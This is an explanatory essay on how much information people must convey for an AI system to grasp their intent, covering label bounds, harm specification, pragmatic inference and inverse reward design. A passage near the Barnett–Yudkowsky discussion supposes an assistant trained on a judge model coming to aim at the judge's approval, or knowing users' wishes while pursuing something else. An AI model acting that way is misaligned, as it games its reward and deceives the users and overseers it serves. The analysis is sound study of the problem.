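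Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a Fano bound for many labels about one fixed reward function. It contains a sum over the labels instead of a single capacity, so it falls as labels accumulate. How fast it falls depends on the reviewers' attention. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a reviewer prefers one answer to another are

η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in value that the reviewer would see after careful thought, β is how much attention they give it, and η covers habits such as favouring longer answers. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two answers is better, with at most a 5% chance of error. If reviewers have no such habits and are right 73% of the time, this takes at least 4 labels. If inattention lowers their accuracy to 52.5%, it takes at least 325. The minimum grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention means about four times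 as many labels are needed.

If attention is zero, no number of labels is enough. When every reviewer misses a subtle error, the votes split evenly, and each vote has one bit of entropy but carries no information about which answer is better. From the votes alone, the developer can't tell whether reviewers missed an error or the answers are equally good. Xing also proves that any pattern of votes is consistent with any reward function, given suitable reviewer habits, so more votes of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases.

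More labels can make a developer more confident in a wrong ranking. In Xing's example, A is better than B, B is better than C, and the majority picks the better item in every pair. But reviewers notice B's advantage over C much more readily than A's advantage over B or C. Developers usually fit such votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score and predicts votes from the differences between scores. In this example, the model ranks B above A no matter how many votes it is fitted to. The same votes would give the correct order if developers looked only at which item won each pair.

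Xing looked for this kind of distortion in 15,001 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes contained patterns that no set of scores can reproduce, and the mismatch was larger than chance would explain (p = 0.008). The effect was small, about 0.0013 bits per comparison after correcting for noise. Pooling votes from different people and prompts can also create such patterns, so the result doesn't show that inattention was the cause.

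Only part of Cao's claim holds, and it concerns individual requests. If a user's signal omits a detail that can't be inferred from other users' wishes, labels about other people's requests won't supply it, however many there are.

### Whether harm can be fully specified

Some researchers think that certain things can't be conveyed completely, even with unlimited labels and text. Young (2025) argues this about harm in *What is Harm?*. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the contents of a system's specification. Young's central theorem is that I(O;I) < H(O), meaning that a specification never contains all the information about harm.

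Part of this is true by definition, since mutual information is H(O) − H(O|I) and so can't exceed H(O). But the two are equal whenever the specification determines which situations are harmful, because H(O|I) is then zero. To rule out equality, Young adds the premise that harm is external to the specification and therefore contains information the specification lacks.

The second half of that premise doesn't follow from the first. Suppose a regulator divides the sixteen kinds of file into those the company may erase and those it must keep, and publishes the list. The decision is external to the assistant, but sixteen yes/no entries in its prompt capture it completely. Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain everything about its territory. But a map can show which side of the river every house is on, and harm in this framework is also a two-way classification.

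Young's own discussion of how to test the theory uses ≤ instead of <, which allows equality. Young imagines a thousand medical triage cases where the entropy of harm is 0.8 bits and a system captures 0.4. That result would show only that this particular system is incomplete, which is a much weaker claim. Young also argues from "semantic entropy", the uncertainty about what a word such as "harm" means, and conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment while it is above zero. But a message can remove uncertainty that existed before it, as when a full specification conveyed all 4 bits of entropy in the sixteen file requests.

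The premise is more plausible for particular kinds of harm. If a court will decide next year whether a practice is harmful, and nothing today determines its decision, then a specification written today can't contain the answer. People may also disagree because their values differ. In Young's triage example, doctors can treat five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, and the right choice depends on whether they should minimise total harm or the worst individual harm. Without an agreed classification, a specification has nothing to match. These are good reasons to expect gaps in any rulebook for an open-ended job, but they depend on facts about courts and people that have to be established separately for each kind of harm. Some gaps also cause little trouble, because a specification can include an instruction to ask when a new case comes up.

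Young proposes the ratio I(O;I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with lower ratios meaning more danger. But in the file example, the instruction with the lower ratio is safer. An instruction that settles two of the three open questions, those about drafts and age, has a ratio of 2/3 and leaves 50 units of expected harm. One that settles only the third, whether to erase, has a ratio of 1/3 and leaves 3 units.

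### Agreeing on many tasks

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) calculates how much N agents, human or AI, have to communicate before they agree on M tasks. Each task has D possible situations and a function that scores every situation from 0 to 1. The agents start with different probabilities for the situations, and each can tell only some of them apart. They announce the scores they expect, and each announcement helps the others rule out situations and update their own expectations. They have agreed when, on every task, any two agents' expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

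The agents are honest and perfectly rational, and they have unlimited computing power. Nayebi chose these favourable assumptions so that any difficulty left over would apply to real people and systems too. The paper proves three lower bounds, where ν measures how far apart the agents' starting probabilities are:

| Restriction on the exchange | Bits needed grow at least in proportion to |
|---|---|
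| None | M N² log(1/ε) |
| The agents' beliefs end up less than half as far apart as they began | M N² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Each bit shifts the odds by at most a fixed factor, and the agents first construct a shared prior by a standard method | M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The log(1/ε) term reflects precision, since specifying a number between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 takes about 6.6 bits. With one user and one assistant, N² is a constant, so the amount of communication needed depends mainly on M and D. D can become enormous. The folder of ten files had 59,049 possible outcomes, and one with twenty files would have about 3.5 billion. In the last row, D appears only as a multiplier of ν, so it drops out when the parties start with the same probabilities.

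Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives or deciding which come first. The general bound alone doesn't justify calling the problem intractable. If its unspecified constant is about one, a thousand tasks at 6.6 bits each need some 6,600 bits, roughly the information in 5,000 characters of English. The number of bits becomes prohibitive when there are nearly as many tasks as situations, which is like negotiating each situation separately. The bounds also describe worst cases. Some sets of tasks require this many bits, but an assistant that knows how a user treats the May reports may need very little more information to handle the June ones.

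For comparison, Nayebi describes a procedure that always reaches agreement, in a number of messages that grows with MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). He uses it to show that agreement is possible, but it would be impractical as a working method. With one task (M = 1), two agents (N = 2), and ε and δ both at 0.1, the second term is already 1.28 million. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the agents are right. The user and the assistant may both wrongly expect that erasing the drafts will do no harm.

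The paper's other main result concerns agents with limited computing power, which have to learn about situations by sampling them. They see too few of the rare situations where a mistake would do great harm. If one folder in 10,000 holds the only copy of a contract, a test on 1,000 random folders has a 90% chance of missing every such folder. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the dangerous cases instead of spreading it evenly.

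*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) uses the gap between how finely an AI and a human can distinguish situations to derive a different minimum. This minimum is the difference between the base-2 logarithms of the number of situations each can distinguish. If an assistant can tell 1,024 situations apart and its user only 16, the minimum is 10 − 4 = 6 bits. The theory shows how the minimum grows with the gap, but nobody can yet use it to calculate a figure for a real person and a real language model.

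### Comparisons, scores and written corrections

A choice from a fixed menu can carry at most the logarithm of the number of options in information. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines comparisons that allow ties and ratings from 1 to 10. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves the same limit for picking the best of several training runs, and notes that a few bits of selection can still change the score substantially. For written feedback, the table uses Scarlett's average of 1.34 bits per character.

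| Feedback | Bits |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, or a comparison without ties | at most 1 |
| A comparison with ties allowed | at most 1.58 |
| The best of eight results | at most 3 |
| A rating from 1 to 10 | at most 3.32 |
| A written correction of 100 characters | about 134 |

Most feedback carries much less information about what the person wants than its format allows. When two answers are equally likely to be the better one, a comparison carries 0.16 bits if the reviewer is right 73% of the time, and 0.002 bits if the reviewer is right 52.5% of the time. Most of the 134 bits in a written correction only distinguish it from other things the person might have written, as with the user's original sentence.

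A comparison may also test for the wrong behaviour. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) analyses systems that learn several kinds of behaviour from clips. Suppose half of all clips show nothing useful and the rest are split evenly among ten useful behaviours. A reviewer who names the behaviour in a random clip provides useful information half the time. A comparison of two random clips tests for one behaviour chosen in advance, so it helps only if exactly one clip shows that behaviour, which happens 9.5% of the time.

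Scores have a similar weakness, because two different errors can receive the same number. In *STRIDE*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems using written criticism of each step from a critic model, which they trained at the same time. On a standard set of problems, one model trained this way reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 81.4% when the critic's judgments were converted to numerical scores and 74.6% when the feedback covered only the final answer.

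The difference was clearest on problems where every attempt failed. All the attempts then get the same score, so the scores carry zero bits and the model can't learn from them. With written criticism, 6.8% of new attempts succeeded. But Zhang and colleagues also let the model restart from several earlier steps, and 3.8% succeeded when it restarted without criticism, so the criticism accounts for only part of the gain.

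*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring how much other feedback a written message can replace. Its system searches for good designs, such as a car body that is both light and safe, and uses a language model to convert a person's comments into preferences between designs. Averaged over ten test problems, one written message per round did as well as or better than 8 to 16 comparisons, especially in the first few rounds. It also matched 8 to 16 exact scores. An exact score can carry far more bits than a comparison, so the number of bits can't explain the result. The likelier explanation is that a score describes one design, while a comment such as "safety matters more than weight" applies to all of them.

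Comparisons and exact scores caught up in later rounds. Words are also often vague, which is why *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) collects a written reason with each comparison. In the experiments by Kobalczyk and colleagues, another language model played the person and had a written description of the exact goal. Messages from a user without a settled goal may well be worth fewer comparisons.

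## What shared background saves

"Clear out the old reports" is a good enough instruction for a colleague who did the same job last spring. They know that this company judges reports old by version rather than date, leaves drafts alone and never erases anything. The sentence conveys only one of the four bits, and the colleague's prior supplies the other three.

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, put this in terms of entropy. Let M be the meaning and C the context, which for them covers everything from the surrounding words to general knowledge of the world. Whenever the context is informative about the meaning,

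H(M|C) < H(M)

An efficient message conveys only H(M|C) bits, because anything more would repeat what the receiver already knows. For the colleague, H(M) is 4 bits and H(M|C) is 1, so the sentence is enough. A stranger without the shared background would still see eight possible requests. Efficient language therefore looks ambiguous out of context.

Piantadosi and colleagues also argue that ambiguity lets speakers reuse easy words. "Run" can mean a run in baseball or a run in a pair of tights. The two hardly ever come up together, so using a longer word for one of them would waste effort. If speakers reuse easy words this way, those words should have more meanings. In English, German and Dutch dictionaries, shorter and more frequent words did have more homophones, and in English they also had more senses.

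Two later studies produced similar patterns without any pressure for efficiency. Trott and Bergen (2020), in *Why do human languages have homophones?*, built artificial vocabularies with the sound patterns and word lengths of five real languages, but with no pressure to reuse words. These vocabularies had more homophones than the real languages, and their homophones were even more concentrated among short words. Caplan, Kodner and Yang (2020), in *Miller's monkey updated*, reproduced the dictionary patterns with a program that makes up words and assigns meanings at random. There are few possible short words, so chance alone produces more homophones among them.

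We therefore can't learn from the dictionaries whether languages became ambiguous because ambiguity is efficient. The entropy argument doesn't depend on the answer, because a speaker can save words by relying on context however the ambiguities arose. But it requires the speaker and listener to have very similar expectations, which a user and an AI system may not have.

### When the two priors differ

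*Compression without a common prior* (Juba, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) drops the assumption that both sides have identical priors. If two people have identical priors, they can number all possible thoughts from most to least likely and just say the number. But if the assistant ranks the user's third most likely request fourth, "3" conveys the wrong request. One extra item near the top of the assistant's list would shift every number after it.

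Their alternative lets the sender's prior p and the receiver's prior q differ by up to a factor α on every message m:

q(m)/α ≤ p(m) ≤ α q(m)

If α is 2 and the user gives a request a probability of 10%, the assistant gives it between 5% and 20%. Neither needs to know the other's exact figures. The scheme has three steps:

1. Both sides share a dictionary that gives each message one expression of every length, chosen at random. A one-bit expression stands for about half of all messages, and a ten-bit expression for about one in a thousand.
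2. The sender picks the shortest expression for which the intended message is, under p, more than α² times as likely as any other message with the same expression.
3. The receiver looks up everything the expression could mean and chooses whatever is likeliest under q.

The factor is α² because the receiver may find the intended message α times less likely than the sender does, and a competing message α times more likely. Suppose the user's words fit only two requests, archiving the reports and erasing them, and the user considers archiving nine times as likely. An assistant whose priors are within a factor of 2 of the user's must consider archiving at least 9/4 times as likely as erasing, so it gets the request right. If the priors can differ by a factor of 4, the assistant might consider archiving only 9/16 as likely as erasing, so the user has to say more.

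The length of the message follows from a count of rivals. Probabilities add up to one, so fewer than α²/p(m) messages are likely enough to compete with m, and each extra bit halves the number that share its expression. The average length is at most

H(p) + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits

Each doubling of α adds two bits. The sender chooses α to suit the audience. Juba and colleagues give the example of a researcher who can use a smaller α in a paper for close colleagues than in one for an interdisciplinary audience. Likewise, a user can be brief with an assistant that has looked after the folder for a year, but should spell things out for a new one.

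If ambiguity were banned, so that no expression could stand for two messages even in different contexts, at least one of the |M| possible messages would take at least log₂ |M| − 1 bits, even when both sides were certain it was coming. That is 3 bits for the sixteen requests and about 19 for a million.

Juba and colleagues proved only that the extra length must be at least log₂ α, and asked whether a better scheme could achieve that. Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, proved that no scheme can if the receiver must always be right, because the extra length is then close to 2 log₂ α in the worst case. If the receiver may be wrong with probability ε, log₂ α + log₂(1/ε) + 1 extra bits are enough. For priors that differ by up to a factor of α = 1,024, accepting a 1% error rate lowers the upper bound on the extra length from 22 bits to about 18.

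These figures are higher than the KL divergence, which is the number of extra bits needed to steer an agent whose probabilities the sender knows, and which can't exceed log₂ α here. They are higher because a sender who doesn't know q has to choose words that work for every receiver in the permitted range. Braverman and Juba point out that KL divergence is again roughly the right figure if the receiver can tell the sender when to stop. So when a user doesn't know an assistant's habits, much of the extra message length is due to communication being one-way.

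The theory also treats every misreading as equally bad. Juba and colleagues left open how to handle some misreadings being worse than others. And the theory assumes a shared dictionary, so it doesn't help when the two sides have different concepts.

### Differences about what the message is for

*Communication with Contextual Uncertainty* (Ghazi, Komargodski and colleagues, 2015) studies a sender who is unsure what the receiver will use the message for. Alice knows x, Bob knows y, and Bob wants to work out g(x, y). Alice doesn't know g, only a function f that gives the same answer for most inputs. In the file job, the user might know which projects have closed, while the assistant can see the files and has to decide which ones can be removed. The user knows only roughly what rule the assistant will apply.

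Suppose one k-bit message is enough when both sides know the rule. Ghazi and colleagues proved that a message of the order of k(1 + I) bits is enough when they don't, where I is the mutual information between x and y. If x and y are independent, not sharing the rule lengthens the message by only a constant factor. That factor can be large, because it grows with the inverse square of the extra error allowed. For example, an extra error of 10 percentage points contributes a factor of 100.

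Uncertainty about the function can require much more communication when the inputs are closely related. In one artificial case, one bit is enough if both sides know the function. If they don't, Bob can't do noticeably better than guessing unless they exchange on the order of √n bits, where n is the length of each input. The functions compute whether a count over certain positions is odd or even, so a sender with a slightly wrong list of positions sends a useless bit.

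Ghazi and colleagues proved that it can take more communication for the two sides to agree on the function beforehand than to ignore the context and send x in full. A user who tries to settle what "old" means for every possible file could end up typing more than one who just lists the files to archive.

### How much a wish has to say

All of this depends on the receiver having a prior that is at least roughly right. A long-running argument about AI begins with a receiver that has no prior about what people want. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building can't give it instructions in English, so the user identifies her from a photograph and asks for her distance from the centre of the building to increase. The request is met when the gas main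 explodes and throws her body into the air.

"Get my mother out of the building" sounds like a complete request because a human rescuer wouldn't consider blowing up the building. A machine without that shared background might, and forbidding explosions doesn't solve the problem, because the mother could then fall from a window and break her neck. The user also cares whether she is burned or traumatised and, somewhat less, whether the family dog survives. Yudkowsky argues that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He accepts that a finite message could describe all of a person's judgments, since the brain is finite, but says it would not be short.

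The example supports the claim that adding a few conditions isn't enough, but the essay doesn't estimate how long the full message would be. The conclusion also applies only to a powerful receiver, since Yudkowsky exempts genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". A file assistant that is only permitted to move files to one archive can safely follow instructions that don't cover morality.

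Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had since made a large part of the problem easier. Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, had written about the difficulty of value identification, which means producing an explicit function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already make this distinction in text about as well as an ordinary person, and that it generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said. A developer could therefore ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function.

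Barnett claimed that MIRI had considered two things hard, specifying a function that captures human values and getting a system to pursue it, and that the first now looked easier. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI never to understand them.

In a note added to the essay in 2024, Yudkowsky replied that it had always been about the complexity of what developers would have to get a system to want, not about what a superintelligence could understand or predict. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Barnett quotes, likewise thinks most of the difficulty is in getting a powerful system to pursue any chosen goal at all, rather than in choosing the goal. These replies don't refute most of Barnett's narrower claim. A system can't pursue a function that nobody can specify, so progress on specifying one matters even if the harder part remains unsolved.

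### Describing a value and pointing to it

The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. One is K(V), the length of the shortest program that gives a person's judgment V of any outcome. This is the Kolmogorov complexity that Yudkowsky's essay refers to. Another is K(V|M), the length of the shortest such program when it can call on a model M that already represents a great deal about people. Apart from small terms,

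K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V|M)

K(V) can be very large even when K(V|M) is very small. Similarly, two people who have the same folder open can refer to a long document in it by saying only "file 323".

Nobody has measured K(V), but the failed patches in Yudkowsky's essay suggest that it is large. If a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights reproduced someone's judgments perfectly, K(V) would be at most about 1.6 trillion bits, plus the size of the program that runs the model and the question put to it. The true figure could be far lower, because most of what the weights encode has nothing to do with that person's values. Barnett's evidence doesn't conflict with a large K(V), since GPT-4 learned about people from an immense amount of text.

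His evidence does bear on K(V|M). The question "Would the person who gave this instruction be happy with the result?" has 68 characters, or about 90 bits by Scarlett's estimate for English. If a model's answers always matched the person's own, those 90 bits would be enough to point to the person's judgment. MIRI's side had expected some saving of this kind. Barnett quotes an Arbital page saying that a function for finding our values from evidence could plausibly be much simpler than the values written out. The page added that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a function had quickly failed.

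There is good evidence that pointing now works in ordinary cases, but the evidence is weaker for unusual ones. A system that searches hard for highly rated outcomes will tend to find ones the model has rated wrongly, and few people have checked those. The user still has to supply any preference that differs from what people typically want.

Neither quantity determines what the assistant comes to aim at. Suppose a developer trains the file assistant on the verdicts of a second model that judges whether users would be happy. The assistant could come to aim at what users want, or at whatever the judge approves. If the two coincide on every training job, the verdicts carry zero bits about which aim the assistant has adopted, however many jobs there are. More varied jobs could supply those bits. But even with more information, an assistant may represent the user's wishes accurately and describe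 them on request while something else determines what it does.

The evidence here is less direct. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* contends that current systems have to grasp concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early in their development, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't direct human motives toward a concept such as genetic fitness. This gives more reason for hope than the Outcome Pump suggests, but the essay grants that a system can know a concept without being motivated by it. Correct answers about values are therefore not enough to establish a system's motives, and testing them requires experiments on what the system does.

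### Wrongly assuming that the background is shared

Even a willing receiver can misinterpret a message if its background differs from the sender's by more than either of them thinks. In Juba and colleagues' scheme, the receiver always outputs the interpretation it considers most likely, without checking whether the two priors are within a factor of α of each other, and nothing in the output shows whether it is wrong.

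Suppose again that the user's words fit two requests, and that the user finds archiving nine times as likely as erasing. The user assumes that α is 2, so the short sentence seems safe. But the assistant has come from a company where people who said "clear out" nearly always meant "erase", so it finds erasing nine times as likely as archiving. Its remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, the same as if the two priors matched. It can honestly report being 90% sure, so a rule that makes it ask questions only when it is less than 80% sure won't prompt it to ask.

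A cautious default might keep the assistant from erasing the reports. With the losses used earlier for the safe default, erasing is the better choice only if the assistant is more than about 98% certain that the user meant it. At 90%, the assistant would archive the reports despite its mistake, but slightly more one-sided experience would push its certainty past the threshold, and it would erase them.

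The assistant could also allow for a larger gap between the priors. If it allowed for a factor of 4, it would see that the user might consider archiving more likely, and it would have a reason to ask. Braverman and Juba discuss a variant of the problem in which the receiver must output a special symbol whenever it would otherwise be wrong. Their scheme can be adapted to do this, but its guarantee still depends on a correct limit on how far apart the priors are, and an assistant whose limit is too low will be confident in that limit too.

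Talking it over may not reveal that two people mean different things. Halpern and Kets (2012), in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*, model people who interpret the same words differently and may not realise that the words are ambiguous. The economist Robert Aumann proved that people with a common prior can't knowingly go on disagreeing, but Halpern and Kets show that this result fails once language is ambiguous. The user and the assistant can also wrongly believe they agree, because both say that the old reports should be cleared out but mean different things by it.

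Juba and colleagues suggest that a computer sending a document to a printer first try a short message that assumes a small α. If a checksum shows that the printer has reconstructed the wrong document, the computer tries again with a larger α. An instruction to an assistant has no checksum, and once the assistant has erased files, it may be too late to try again. The closest substitute is a list of the files to be erased, provided the user reads it before the assistant erases them.

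## Inferring intent from the choice of words

An assistant can sometimes avoid a misreading by considering what the user could have typed but didn't. Suppose it is unsure whether "Clear out the old reports" means archive or erase. A user who wanted the reports erased could easily have typed "Delete the old reports". This user didn't, which is some evidence that they want the reports archived.

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of such inferences in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating and work out what meaning would make the speaker's words a sensible choice. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would normally have said "all". The speaker can cancel this suggestion by adding "in fact,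 they all are", but can't deny the literal claim that some are red without contradicting themselves.

### From literal to pragmatic listeners

The Rational Speech Acts framework, or RSA, expresses Grice's idea in probabilities. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, summarise it in three equations, where w is what the speaker has in mind, u is an utterance and ∝ means "is proportional to":

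Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ ℒ(u, w)

Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β U(u, w))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) P(w)

ℒ(u, w) is 1 if the words u literally fit w and 0 if they don't. The usefulness U of an utterance is normally ln L₀(w | u), so the speaker favours words that make a literal listener more likely to guess w, and β sets how strongly. The pragmatic listener then infers w by combining the prior P(w) with how likely the speaker would be to choose those words for each possible w.

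Suppose that archiving and erasing are equally likely, that β is 1, and that users have only two phrases to choose from:

| | "Clear out the old reports" | "Delete the old reports" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's probability of "archive" | 1/2 | 0 |
| How often a user who wants to archive types this | 1 | 0 |
| How often a user who wants to erase types this | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's probability of "archive" | 3/4 | 0 |

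A user who wants to erase types "Delete" twice as often as "Clear out" because a literal listener is twice as likely to understand it. A user who wants to archive always types "Clear out", so that phrase is three times as likely to come from them, and the pragmatic listener becomes 75% sure of archiving. Its uncertainty about whether the user wants to archive or erase falls from 1 bit to 0.81 bits. The earlier count, which gave no information on this choice, was based on the assumption that both kinds of user were equally likely to type the sentence.

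If β is 3, meaning that users choose their words more carefully, the probability of archiving rises to 90%. It also rises if the user and the assistant each allow for the other's reasoning. With β at 1, another round of this reasoning raises the probability from 3/4 to 5/6, the next raises it to 7/8, and further rounds bring it closer to 1. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) defines this series for any number of rounds, including the limit. The user hasn't typed anything more, so the added confidence is justified only if the user does reason that many rounds ahead.

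The result also depends on which alternative phrases the assistant considers. If users might equally well type "Archive the old reports", both kinds of user have a clearer phrase than "Clear out", and the probability that someone who types "Clear out" wants the reports erased returns to 50%. If the assistant considers "Archive" but overlooks "Delete", that probability becomes 75%. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) calls this a crucial difficulty for open-ended language, where the relevant alternatives depend on knowledge of the world.

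Figures of speech are another problem. *(RSA)^2* (2025) points out that the standard listener gives zero probability to any reading that the literal meaning excludes. If a user asks an assistant that works this way to clear out "the reports from the Stone Age", the assistant can't conclude that the user means the ones from 2009. The paper proposes a listener that also considers which rhetorical strategy the speaker is using.

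### Speaking to improve what the listener does

In the usual RSA model, the speaker wants the listener to form the right belief, which is success at Weaver's semantic level. Sumers and colleagues instead model a speaker who wants the listener to earn the highest reward, so the listener's beliefs matter only insofar as they affect its actions. This places their model at Weaver's effectiveness level.

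Their setting is a guide advising tourists who pick mushrooms. Each mushroom has a colour and a texture, and its reward is the sum of their values: green is worth +2, blue −2, spotted +1, striped −1, and red and solid nothing. Each patch offers three of the nine kinds, and the tourist picks one. The guide sends a single message, which can take either of two forms:

- An **instruction**, such as "take the spotted red one", conveys part of a policy. A literal tourist obeys it wherever that mushroom is available and otherwise picks at random.
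- A **description**, such as "green is +2", conveys part of the reward function. The tourist can use it in any patch with green mushrooms.

Which is better depends on the horizon H, the number of patches the tourist will visit. The guide can see only the present patch, so the usefulness of a message is

U = (1/H) U_present + (1 − 1/H) U_future

where U_future is the average reward over all the patches the tourist might come across later. Suppose the best mushroom in view is the spotted red one and none is green. The instruction to take it earns 1 now, but only 0.25 on average in later patches, two thirds of which won't have that kind. "Green is +2" doesn't help in this patch but earns about 1.28 on average in later ones. The guide should therefore give the instruction if the tourist is going home afterwards, and the description if three more patches lie ahead.

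Simulations over all 84 possible patches showed the same pattern. Instructions worked better when the listener acted once under supervision, and descriptions worked better when it had to act alone later. Under supervision, the advantage of instructions grew with the number of mushrooms available, because a single description often can't identify the best of many. Likewise, "archive the May report" is enough for the file assistant today, but "keep anything the auditors have cited" will still be useful next month.

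Sumers and colleagues then tested real speakers. Ninety-nine participants each advised 28 tourists, whose itineraries showed one, two or four patches, by choosing one of nine instructions or sixteen descriptions for each tourist. This produced 2,772 utterances. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists with one patch to visit and descriptions to the others.

The researchers fed these utterances to several simulated listeners. A pragmatic listener infers the values that would have led a guide to choose this message. To do so it needs the horizon, because an instruction from a guide who was thinking only of the present patch is weak evidence about other patches. One version infers the horizon as well, by adding up over the possibilities:

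L₁(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H S₁(u | w, s, H) P(H) P(w)

Here, s is the present patch. An instruction makes a short horizon more likely, and a description makes a long one more likely. The last column of the table below comes from a further simulation in which listeners also learned from the mushrooms they picked.

| Listener | Average reward in later patches | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Receives no message | – | 12.14 |
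| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Picking at random would earn 0 on average and knowing every value would earn 1.75. With one short message, the best listener earned a little over half of that maximum. Listeners that inferred the horizon did about as well as listeners that knew it.

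Compared with a literal reading, the listener that inferred the horizon gained 0.42 on each instruction but lost 0.07 on each description. The loss arose because it interpreted descriptions as coming from a guide who cares only about rewards. Such a guide should exaggerate, for instance by claiming that spotted is +2 when it is +1, to make sure the tourist picks spotted mushrooms. Participants almost always chose the true description instead, so the listener failed to take accurate values at face value. By the paper's figures, a listener that read instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have earned about 0.97.

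The experiment made pragmatic inference easier in two ways. Participants had learned the values and passed a quiz on them, so they had a definite intent to convey, and the menu gave the listener a complete list of alternatives. Someone who asks an assistant to clear out a folder may not have a definite intent, and the assistant won't have such a list.

### Written rewards as messages

A developer who writes a reward function is also choosing an utterance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the corresponding inference inverse reward design. They assume that developers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If r* is the true reward, r the written one and M that environment, then

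P(r | r*, M) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that r produces in M)

Bayes' rule turns this into probabilities for r* given r. If two candidates for the true reward favour the same behaviour in M, the written reward is not evidence for one over the other, even if it is one of the two.

Suppose a developer has in mind a company that backs everything up nightly, and rewards an assistant for each old report that leaves the folder. Neither erasing nor archiving a report would lose it permanently there, so the developer had no reason to mention permanent loss. If the assistant is then used at a company with no backups and takes the reward literally, it will erase reports. If it instead treats the reward as evidence of what the developer wants, it will recognise that the developer may well object to permanent loss, and can archive the reports to be safe.

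The researchers tested the idea on a simulated robot whose designer preferred dirt paths to grass and hadn't thought of lava, which was absent from the training map. The robot sampled rewards the designer might have meant and planned for the worst of them. It avoided lava far more often than a robot that took the written reward literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first had to label the terrain from noisy measurements. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot, and its labels made it harder for the other robot to infer which rewards the designer might have meant.

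A robot that plans for the worst would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. Its plan also depends on an arbitrary choice of what counts as zero reward. If one action always scores zero, the robot takes it unless an alternative is better under every reward in the sample. An assistant that manages files would therefore do nothing when in doubt if its developer set the zero at "leave the files alone", but would archive them if the developer set it at "archive". Setting the zero amounts to choosing a safe default, which the written reward doesn't specify.

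### Commands in the middle of a task

People often give commands while doing something, and what they are doing helps explain the command. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that uses both the person's actions and the command. In one of the paper's puzzles, there are three red keys, and a player heading for a gem behind a locked door asks, "Can you pass me the red key?"

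CLIPS assumes that the player has a plan for themselves and the assistant, carries out their own part, and sometimes puts a few steps of the plan into words. A language model estimates how likely the player would be to say those words if they had a given plan. CLIPS combines this estimate with the player's movements to infer the player's goal, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost to the player.

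In 30 such puzzles, 97% of the keys and doors that CLIPS chose were the right ones, compared with 83% for human participants and at most 65% for systems that read the command literally. Using only the words gave 90%, and using only the movements gave 43%. CLIPS could also help without resolving every ambiguity. When a player asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it picked the one that led to both of the gems the player might want.

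If an assistant that reasons like this treats its own actions as part of the player's plan, it may take the fact that it hasn't yet moved as evidence that the player's goal requires no help. CLIPS avoids this mistake by learning only from what the player does.

The method checks every possible goal, which is feasible when the goals are four gems or a dozen household tasks, but not when they include everything a user might want done to a folder. The researchers measured the time CLIPS saved by testing it with a simulated player who followed a joint plan, which is how the method assumes people behave.

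### Mistaking ordinary users for careful ones

With β at 3, the 90% confidence in archiving is right only if users consider "Delete" before typing "Clear out". If users who want the reports erased type either phrase with equal probability, the right figure is 67%. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) analysed the mistake of assuming that people choose what to convey informatively when they don't. They studied demonstrations rather than sentences, but the inference has the same form.

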